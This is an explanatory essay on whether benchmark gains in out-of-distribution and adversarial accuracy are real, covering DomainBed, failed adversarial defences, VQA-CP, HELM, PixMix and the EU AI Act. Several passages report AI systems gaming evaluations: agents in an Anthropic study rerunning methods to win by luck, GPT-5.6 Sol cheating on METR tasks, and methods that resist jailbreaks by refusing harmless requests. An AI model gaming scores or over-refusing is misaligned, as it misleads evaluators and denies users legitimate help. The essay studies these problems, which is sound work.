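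The specialised methods may still be useful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier papers, augmented the data more and tuned carefully, and some specialised methods might have improved just as much with the same changes. They say that their result does not refute earlier work.

Under equal conditions, standard training averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, the best specialised method 67.2% and the worst 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing settings, and no method beat standard training's average by more than one point under any of them. On these datasets, most of the advantage that papers had claimed over standard training therefore came from comparing new methods with a weak version of it.

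The averages do hide some differences between datasets. Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, beat standard training by 1.7 points on wildlife photographs and 1.5 on Office-Home, but trailed it by 1.4 on PACS and 1.6 on DomainNet, the largest dataset. Some methods may therefore help with particular shifts.

### Choosing models on the test domain

If researchers choose a method's settings by accuracy on data from the test domain, the score rises for two reasons. One is luck. Suppose 20 versions of a forest classifier all have a true accuracy of 70% in the second forest, and the ecologists score each on 1,000 photographs from there. Chance alone gives these scores a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 1.4 points. If the scores vary independently, the expected value of the highest is

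$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j\le 20}\hat{A}_j\Big] \approx A + 1.87\,\sigma \approx 72.7\%$$

where $A$ is the true accuracy and $\hat{A}_j$ is the score of version $j$. A team that reports the winner's score would overstate its accuracy by almost three points. Scoring the winner again on fresh photographs from the second forest would remove this error.

New photographs from the second forest wouldn't remove the other effect, which is that the settings now suit that forest. An OOD test is meant to estimate accuracy in a place from which nobody has labelled data. A team that chose its settings using labelled photographs from the test location has measured accuracy on an easier task.

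Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured this effect separately by using one part of each test domain to choose settings and another to compute the score. The largest change was on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method that looks for features with the same relationship to the label in every training domain. Its apparent lead over standard training depends almost entirely on how researchers choose the settings:

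| Data used to choose the settings | Standard training (%) | IRM (%) | IRM's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains for both | 52.0 | 51.8 | −0.2 |
| Training domains for standard training, test domain for IRM | 52.0 | 70.2 | +18.2 |
| Test domain for both | 58.5 | 70.2 | +11.7 |

The middle row is the comparison that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against, and readers can't detect it in a paper that doesn't explain how its authors chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain and didn't let it choose the best point to stop training. Even so, standard training's average over the seven datasets rose from 67.0% to 68.9%. Researchers who evaluate on the test domain more often can gain more, and in the extreme case they could train on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a domain generalization method as incomplete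 unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) objects to DomainBed. If the training domains contain a shortcut, the validation data taken from them contain it too. A model that relies on the shortcut then gets a high validation score, and researchers discard the settings that let a method remove it. DomainBed may therefore make some methods look worse than they are.

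The 11.7-point lead in the last row supports this objection. With suitable settings, IRM can outperform standard training on Colored MNIST. But finding those settings took labelled data from the test domain, and someone who has such data could also train on them. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged almost two points below standard training, even when both used settings chosen with test-domain data.

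### Defences that failed a second test

Published gains in adversarial accuracy have held up even less well. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine had been presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hides harmful input changes from attack programs without removing them. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and one of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

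Researchers responded by testing more carefully. Almost no papers on defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested 13 newer defences from three leading conferences, and all fell well below their claimed accuracy. Most did not improve on an undefended model. Tramèr and colleagues showed their results to the designers of every defence. The designers of 12 replied, and all agreed that the attacks worked.

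If the 13 defences had been a random sample, this result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of such defences would fail. But Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas and left out defences they expected to fail in the same way as another. They reported every defence they chose, so they didn't select the failures afterwards. The two studies show that acceptance at a leading conference was weak evidence that a defence worked, but they don't give a failure rate for the whole field.

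The adversarial score is especially prone to false gains because the team that proposes a defence usually also runs the attacks. If the team puts little effort into attacking its own classifier, the attacks miss changes that would have fooled the model and the score comes out high, whereas little effort in training lowers the in-domain score. The domain generalization papers had a milder form of this problem, since a team that spends little time tuning the standard training baseline makes its own method look better.

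RobustBench reduced the problem by having its organisers run the same strong attacks on every model. Croce and colleagues found that the designers of several published defences had greatly overestimated how accurate their models were under attack. In one case the designers reported 52.4%, but accuracy was 18.5% under the standard attacks and 7.4% under a simple adaptive attack, so the standard attacks exposed most of the error but not all of it. The leading entries in 2021 were still variants of adversarial training, the approach that had survived the 2018 retest.

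Scores rose more slowly once they became more reliable. Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, under the usual limit on how much an attack can change an image, rose by 25 points between the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues and the best model of October 2023. About 21 of those points came by early 2021, when the best entry on RobustBench reached 66.6%, and only 4 came in the next two and a half years.

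In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, Nicholas Carlini describes this as a plateau. He recalls that the trend up to 2020 had suggested accuracy would reach around 90% by the time he spoke. In his view, over 9,000 papers in ten years have produced very limited progress on a small problem. He also describes a defence published at a top security conference whose accuracy fell to 5% when he retested it.

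Carlini's two complaints support different conclusions. The failed defence's gain wasn't real, whereas progress during the plateau was real but slow. A rise of 25 points under the same limit is substantial, even if nearly a third of the images are still misclassified under attack.

Carlini expects false gains to be harder to catch in language models. He says he can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but he doesn't think anyone can do this for a language model. An attacker targeting an image classifier wants a wrong label, which is easy to check. Nobody has an equally precise definition of, say, an answer that gives instructions for building a bomb. An attacker can change text in fewer ways than images, so language models may turn out to be easier to defend, but Carlini worries that researchers won't be able to tell whether they have succeeded.

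### Real gains that did not carry over

A more recent comparison looks like a repeat of DomainBed, but its results are better described as real gains on some tasks that did not carry over to others. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared standard training with eight specialised methods on six datasets and trained 7,402 networks. They chose all settings on the training domains. Some of their results, with the accuracy of a model trained directly on the test domain for comparison, are:

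| Task and inputs | Standard training (%) | MOOSA (%) | MBCD (%) | Trained on the test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video, sound) | 59.78 | 63.76 | 64.87 | 71.05 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video, sound) | 68.93 | 70.95 | 70.17 | 92.81 |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.90 | 78.23 | 69.14 | 99.87 |
| Sentiment of speakers (video, sound, text) | 65.63 | 66.60 | 62.34 | 75.22 |

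MBCD, a method that stops one kind of input from dominating training, gains five points on the kitchen task, but it finishes last of the nine methods on motor faults and loses three points on sentiment. Testing it only on the kitchen task would show a real gain that doesn't extend to the other tasks.

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over standard training. This seems too harsh on MOOSA, which adds extra training exercises such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. MOOSA beats standard training by 1.0 to 8.3 points in all ten averages in their main results, which include other combinations of inputs for the two action datasets. No method in DomainBed did anything comparable. The tables have no error bars, but a lead in all ten averages is unlikely to be luck. Three of the researchers behind the benchmark also designed MOOSA,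 so they may have known better than others how to run it.

Dong and colleagues also added two kinds of corruption to the dataset of humans, animals and cartoon figures. Wind noise in the audio lowered the accuracy of all but one of the methods by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Blurred video lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points. SimMMDG fell from second on clean data to seventh under corruption, while MOOSA came first on both clean and corrupted data. Dong and colleagues take the changes in ranking as evidence that clean scores don't reliably predict accuracy under corruption. But the nine methods were within about three points of one another on clean data, and small differences can easily reorder a group that close, so the evidence is weaker than it seems.

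Gains on ImageNet are also real but do not always carry over to other image tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) evaluated networks trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six practical tasks, including classifying wildlife photographs and satellite images. On several tasks, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better. On some, changes such as data augmentation improved results even when a newer network design did not.

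The result from Fang and colleagues is compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding that in-domain accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for the same task, whereas Fang and colleagues compared accuracy on different tasks. Ecologists choosing a network should therefore test it on their own labelled photographs and give its ImageNet score little weight.

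Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA²Ms*, report a similar mismatch for data in tables. Their model adds up smooth curves, each based on one or two columns of the table. It ranked 11th of 29 on a benchmark of 100 datasets on which models predict a number. They then compared it with LightGBM, a widely used model made of many decision trees that regularly does well on the benchmark. They removed a whole region of each dataset from training and tested both models on that region. They scored the models by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. On 22 datasets, LightGBM's score fell further than their model's by an average of 0.25.

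Two of the 22 datasets account for 62% of that total difference, and the median difference is 0.12. The comparison measures how much each model lost, so a model that started lower could look better than it is. Dimitriadis and colleagues created the shifts by searching for regions that another model predicted poorly. They dropped 18 of their 40 datasets, mostly because both models failed on them. The result is a reason to test other highly ranked tabular models the same way, but it doesn't show that the benchmark's ranking is generally misleading.

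*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on one set of tasks, τ-bench, and barely noticeable gains on another, GAIA. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, but their reliability also improved less than their accuracy.

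One part of reliability is consistency, meaning whether an agent succeeds every time it attempts a task. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent attempts, then

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p^k$$

With $p = 0.8$ and five attempts, the agent succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time but succeeds on all five only 33% of the time. A second agent that always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest would have the same average accuracy, but both figures would be 80%. A company that wants to run the same task every day without supervision would much prefer the second agent.

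These results concern repeated attempts and the quality of an agent's confidence estimates, so they bear only indirectly on OOD or adversarial accuracy. They suggest that recent accuracy gains have carried over only partly to reliability, but not that the gains came at its expense, since reliability also rose.

### Out-of-distribution gains at in-domain expense

The VQA-CP benchmark gives the clearest example of a gain on one measure at the expense of another. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about images, but models could often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". VQA-CP was meant to fix this flaw. It rearranges an existing dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, which means a model that had only learned to guess would do badly.

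In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) noticed that the answers in the test set were roughly the reverse of those in the training set. If 90% of the training answers to a type of question were "yes", most of the test answers were "no". Anyone who knew this could do well by guessing the opposite of the usual training answer. If 90% of the test answers are "no", a program that says "no" at random 90% of the time is right on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82%, of the questions without looking at an image.

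Teney and colleagues built this program and several other simple methods. One used an ordinary trained model but always gave its second-choice answer. Another added copies of the questions paired with random images to the training data, and penalised the model whenever it still favoured the right answer. They tuned the penalty's strength to get the highest overall score on the test set, as many published papers had done.

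| Method | In-domain, all questions (%) | OOD, all questions (%) | OOD, yes/no (%) | OOD, numbers (%) | OOD, other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Random guesses, reversed | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary model's second choice | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| Random-image penalty | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |
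| Best published method overall | – | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |

Random guesses beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. The random-image penalty had the highest overall OOD score, 16.6 points above the ordinary model, but its in-domain score was 10.5 points lower. Nearly all of its OOD gain came from yes/no and number questions. It gained only 0.25 points on the other questions, where reversed guessing doesn't help.

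Many of the published papers also reported in-domain accuracy, but this didn't reveal the drop in accuracy because they usually retrained the method on the original dataset and tested it there. That dataset has more balanced answers, so a method that reverses the common answer does much less harm. Measured this way, the random-image penalty appeared to reduce accuracy by only 2.7 points. The in-domain and OOD scores in such a paper come from two different trained models, so neither score shows how the model with the high OOD score performs on data like its own training data.

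Teney and colleagues found signs of some real improvement. With a weaker penalty, OOD accuracy on the other questions rose by 2.0 points, but in-domain accuracy on them fell by 2.3 points. They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, covering several types of shift, and reporting the results separately.

VQA-CP is strong evidence against replacing an in-domain ranking with an OOD ranking. Its designers chose OOD accuracy to stop models from exploiting a pattern in the training data, but researchers then optimised that score with methods that exploited how the data had been split. Data filtering may be a milder example of the same problem. Its OOD gain in natural language inference came entirely from tests with a known shortcut, and models trained on filtered data did worse on edited sentences.

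Adversarial training also improves one measure while usually worsening another, accuracy on unaltered images. Someone who faces attackers may reasonably accept this trade-off, but reversed guessing is useful only on a test with reversed answers.

Recent language models can also cheat on tests, and the headline figure may then depend on how the evaluators score the cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Any of these figures is comparable with an earlier model's only if the evaluators scored cheating the same way for both.

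### How much of the progress was real

In-domain gains on ImageNet mostly held up on newly collected images, so these cases don't show that benchmark progress in general is an illusion. Fang and colleagues don't dispute those gains, but they question how far the gains extend to other tasks.

OOD accuracy has improved too, although specialised methods contributed less than their designers claimed. The standard training in DomainBed beat earlier published results by using a larger network, more augmentation and better tuning, all of which researchers also use to raise in-domain accuracy. Much larger training sets have produced bigger gains. Dong and colleagues tested the web-trained model CLIP on the dataset of humans, animals and cartoon figures. It scored 91.1% without training on that dataset, against 71.0% for the best specialised method using video and sound. On kitchen actions it scored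 33.0%, well below standard training's 59.8%. As with sketches, CLIP's training data probably included many animals and cartoons, so the first test may be close to in-domain for it.

Gains in adversarial accuracy have also carried over to other measures to some extent. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher adversarial accuracy tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on images from other sources, and to have higher adversarial accuracy on those images too. This correlation among existing models doesn't prove that resistance to attack caused the improvement, but it would be surprising if progress on adversarial accuracy had brought no other benefit.

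The evidence of overstated progress is strongest for claims about particular methods. Papers on adversarial defences often overstated their accuracy, and papers on domain generalization often credited a new method with gains that standard training could match. The best scores on each measure have still risen, including in independent tests.

These studies don't establish what share of published gains is false, because most of the researchers chose areas where they already suspected a problem. They would also have had less reason to write a paper about an area where the gains held up. The study of Kaggle contests by Roelofs and colleagues is closer to a broad sample and found little overfitting, but it covers only in-domain accuracy. No comparable survey has retested a random sample of published OOD or adversarial gains.

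## Whether reporting more measures changes what gets optimised

Many of the papers that exploited VQA-CP also reported an in-domain score, so reporting an extra measure did not by itself stop researchers from optimising for the OOD score. Critics of multi-metric evaluation argue that every new measure is another target, and that a longer list makes it easier to find a measure on which a method looks good. Supporters reply that the evaluation is harder to game if a method has to do well on every measure, whereas the critics assume that one good score is enough.

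### The chance of a flattering column

Suppose a new method is useless, meaning that its true accuracy equals that of standard training on every measure. Its designers test each measure for an improvement and accept a 5% chance of a false positive each time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ measures appears to improve is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If a method has no real effect and each measure independently has a 5% chance of appearing to improve, the chance that at least one appears to improve is 14.3% for three measures and 40.1% for ten. With three measures, the chance that all of them appear to improve is $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%. In practice the measures come from the same trained models, so a lucky random seed can raise several at once. This positive correlation moves both three-measure figures, 14.3% and 0.0125%, towards 5%.

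Trying many versions of a method makes the problem worse. A team that tests 150 useless versions should expect seven or eight of them to pass on any one measure. The chance that any of them passes on all three is about 2%.

A three-column table can also hide many choices, because the team may have picked its OOD dataset or its attack from dozens of options. Researchers can remove this freedom by fixing the measures before they see results, as the organisers of RobustBench do for attacks. They also need to fix the exact data file. Longjohn and colleagues describe how the Iris dataset, a set of flower measurements often used to test classifiers, circulated for years in versions with slightly different values, so published scores on it are not necessarily comparable.

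### What a no-loss rule costs

Even after the measures are fixed, evaluators must still decide what counts as success. The table below compares four rules for declaring success on three independent measures. The "good method" improves every measure by an amount that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Rule for success | Useless method passes | Good method passes |
|---|---|---|
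| Gain on any measure, tested at 5% | 14.3% | 99.2% |
| Gain on any measure, tested at 1.7% | 4.9% | 95% |
| Gain on one measure named in advance | 5% | 80% |
| Gain on all three measures | 0.0125% | 51.2% |

Requiring a gain on every measure almost eliminates false claims but rejects about half of the good methods. With ten measures, it would reject 89% of the good methods. It would also reject a method that greatly improves OOD accuracy and leaves the other measures unchanged, even though many users would be glad to have it.

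A more practical rule requires a gain on one measure named in advance and no loss on the others. A lenient version rejects a method only if the data clearly show a loss, which makes it easy to pass with a small test set. A stricter version requires the data to rule out any loss larger than a stated margin.

The strict version needs a lot of data. Suppose the old and new methods both have a true accuracy of 90% on a measure, and evaluators test each on a separate sample of 1,000 examples. The evaluators then have only a 44% chance of ruling out a two-point loss on that measure, and a 19% chance of doing so on two such measures. With 10,000 examples per sample, they would almost always rule it out on both. Testing both methods on the same examples and comparing their results example by example usually reduces the number needed.

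A no-loss rule would also usually reject adversarial training, although some users willingly accept its cost in ordinary accuracy.

### Rewarding only some of the work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In one version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The worker's cost depends only on the total, $t_1 + t_2$, and the worker would put in some effort even without a bonus. The employer can measure only the first task, so pay takes the form

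$$\text{pay} = \beta + \alpha\,x(t_1)$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed wage, $x$ is measured output and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. If $\alpha$ is above zero, an hour on the first task earns more than an hour on the second, so the worker abandons the second. If the employer gets nothing of value without the second task, the best bonus is therefore zero. The paper's best-known example is teaching, where bonuses for test scores could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

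Publication rewards machine learning researchers much as a bonus rewards employees. If reviewers reward only in-domain accuracy, work on OOD and adversarial accuracy goes unrewarded. Adding those measures to the results table is a way to reward it, but work on whatever the table still omits, such as calibration or a kind of shift that no public dataset contains, remains unrewarded. And if points are easier to gain on one reported measure than on another and reviewers value them equally, researchers will work on the easier one.

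The model's prediction is extreme because every hour spent on one of its two tasks is taken from the other. Some work on classifiers improves several measures at once, as adding training data often does, and in those cases rewarding one measure also improves the others. Reviewers also don't follow a pay formula. Two of the paper's remedies still have counterparts in research. One is to weaken the reward for the measurable task, which for a conference would mean giving less weight to record scores. The other is to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, which is similar to what happens when independent researchers attack a published defence.

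### HELM and its successors

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark suite that reports many measures for every model. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested 30 language models on 16 core tasks, including question answering, summarisation and detecting toxic comments. They scored accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency wherever they could, covering 98 of the 112 combinations of task and measure. Most of the others made no sense, such as the toxicity of a model's output on a task where it writes nothing.

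Earlier evaluations covered an average of 17.9% of HELM's core tasks per model, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. This produced much more comparable data, but the increase came from the work of HELM's own team, so it doesn't show that developers trained their models differently afterwards.

HELM also left out two of the three measures that matter most here, out-of-distribution and adversarial performance. Liang and colleagues did not test distribution shift in general because that requires labelled domains and knowledge of each model's training data. They left out adversarial attacks because these require many queries adapted to each model, which they considered infeasible at that scale. HELM's robustness score is a model's worst result over a fixed set of automatic edits to the input, such as typing errors.

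Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated on every task, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 led on all three. Liang and colleagues think the correlation is partly due to how they measured robustness and fairness. There were still large exceptions, such as TNLG v2, the third most accurate model on questions about stories, which fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the team edited the text. Calibration was less predictable, since more accurate models were better calibrated on one test of common sense, OpenBookQA, but worse calibrated on another, HellaSwag.

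The full grid did not remain the main format. A year later the team released *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a smaller benchmark of general capabilities. The code page of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), where the project is based, came to list two flagship leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety. Separating them departs from the original design. Liang and colleagues had wanted to take every measure on the same tasks, so that readers could see when a gain in accuracy came with a loss elsewhere.

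Other groups did take up the framework. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists versions for medicine, audio and image generation, and the software still includes measures of efficiency, bias and toxicity. But HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations, so they can no longer influence developers of new models.

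### A method designed for the whole list

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) is clearer evidence that a list of measures can change what researchers try to build. The researchers noticed that methods which improved one safety measure often harmed another, so they looked for one that improved them all. Their method, also called PixMix, blends training photographs with fractals and with images that strongly activate parts of a neural network, while keeping the original labels.

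They tested it on five measures besides ordinary accuracy. Some results for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, are below. The flip rate is how often a prediction changes between successive, slightly altered versions of an image. Lower is better except for anomaly detection, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Error on corrupted images (%) | Flip rate (%) | Error under attack (%) | Calibration error (%) | Anomaly detection |
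|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Mixup | 48.0 | 9.5 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 51.5 | 11.3 | 97.2 | 15.2 | 90.3 |
| AugMix | 35.4 | 6.5 | 95.6 | 18.8 | 84.9 |
| PixMix | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

PixMix improves on standard augmentation in every column and dominates AugMix, the strongest earlier method here. Hendrycks and colleagues also call it the first augmentation method to improve every measure, but earlier methods did so in their own tables. AugMix beats standard augmentation on all five CIFAR-100 measures, and both AugMix and AutoAugment, another earlier method, beat it in all 12 ImageNet columns. PixMix's gains are mostly larger.

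Accuracy under attack improved least in practical terms. PixMix reached 7.1%, compared with 3.2% for standard augmentation, and the attack was weak, with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for such images. On ImageNet the same budget reduced every method's accuracy to zero, and Hendrycks and colleagues left those results out of their tables. A reader who counts how many measures improved would give this gain the same credit as a 20-point drop in error on corrupted images.

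Even so, the adversarial column was useful because it showed a weakness that would not have appeared in the corruption results. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced their pictures with an existing set of black-and-white fractals, error on corrupted images was still only 33.9%, but error under attack rose to 98.2%, worse than with standard augmentation.

### When the extra measures decide the score

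PixMix's designers chose to aim for good results on every measure. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, the scoring rule required this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. For each behaviour, five agents proposed methods, trained a model with each method for about 30 minutes and saw the scores.

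The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 70% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on the third scores 29%, compared with 48% under an ordinary mean. If it makes no progress on the third, it scores zero. The evaluators also disqualified any method that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

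Chen and colleagues then tested agents without the joint score. When the agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, scoring each team on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

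By contrast, methods developed under the joint score generalised to new tests and larger models. For all ten behaviours, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Methods chosen partly for their results on that benchmark also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the behaviour in almost every case when another AI invented new scenarios to provoke it.

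This is the most direct evidence that extra measures change what gets optimised, because the single-benchmark teams worked on the same problems with the same kind of agent. But the measures determined the score, and the agents optimised only that score. Human researchers who only report an extra measure face much weaker pressure to optimise it.

The jailbreak experiment also shows why a no-loss rule matters. A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything, so the evaluators also measured how many harmless requests it answered and rejected methods that made it refuse too many. Without that extra measure, over-refusal would have been the easiest way to win. On the HarmBench benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the rule required 58%.

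The rule on general abilities was much less sensitive. All ten selected methods passed, although their scores for following instructions all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test had 200 prompts, and a method failed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. At around 70% accuracy, the intervals separate only when the scores differ by nearly 13 points. A direct test of the difference would detect a drop of 9 or 10 points, so some of these losses are probably real. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule detects a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. With separate samples, they would have needed about 1,300 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop.

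The agents also exploited chance. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these cases the agent simply reran the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. One such rerun, of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. Even when a winning method involved no cheating, it was the best of about 150 scored methods, so its published score is probably a little too high. On deception, the leading method did no better than a middling one in the invented conversations.

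### What it costs to fill the table

Checking several measures takes little compute for a small model. The three tests of general ability in the Anthropic study ran in minutes on one graphics processor. Large models quickly require more compute and money. HELM's first round involved 4,939 runs and 17.4 million queries. The commercial models cost $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 hours of processor time, including 4,200 for BLOOM. A large company can easily afford this, but many university groups can't repeat it for every version of a method.

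Adversarial tests take more computation because they search for errors. A plain accuracy test runs a classifier once per image. At AutoAttack's standard settings, an image that the model still classifies correctly after all four attacks goes through about 1,900 gradient steps and up to 5,000 further queries. Robust models take longest to test because more of their images reach the later attacks. Running HELM with 50 attempts per query would have raised its bill for commercial models to about $1.9 million. Adaptive attacks also need a skilled person to design them, and cheaper computing does not replace that person's time.

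Smaller test sets can reduce the computation needed to measure ordinary accuracy. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) used HELM to study how much testing a reliable ranking needs, and found that they could often cut computation by a factor of 100 or more. Other researchers have estimated models' accuracy on the 14,000 questions of MMLU from 100 chosen questions, with an average error under two points. That error is small enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but too large to rule out a one-point loss. A subset chosen to predict average accuracy may also be a poor predictor of how a model performs under attack.

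A team can save money by running cheap tests on every version of a method and the full set only on the few versions it might publish. It would have to choose the full tests in advance and report all the results, or it could again report only the measures that flatter its method.

### A legal duty to report more than accuracy

Regulators can require measures that researchers have little reason to publish. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity includes protection against adversarial examples and attacks that tamper with training data. Article 13 requires the instructions for use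 to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested the system against.

These categories only roughly match the measures in a research table. Article 15 doesn't require developers to report accuracy on data from a new source separately, and it sets no attack budget or minimum score. A developer could meet its wording with tests whose results can't be compared with a competitor's. But the law ties the appropriate level to a system's intended purpose, which gives developers a reason to design tests around that purpose.

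These duties do not apply yet. An amendment moved their start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports the new dates.

Much of the effect will depend on technical standards, because the law presumes that a system meets a requirement if it follows an officially recognised standard covering it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for writing these standards. If the standards name specific shifts and attacks, developers will have a strong reason to optimise for those and put less effort into the rest, which is the problem Holmström and Milgrom described.
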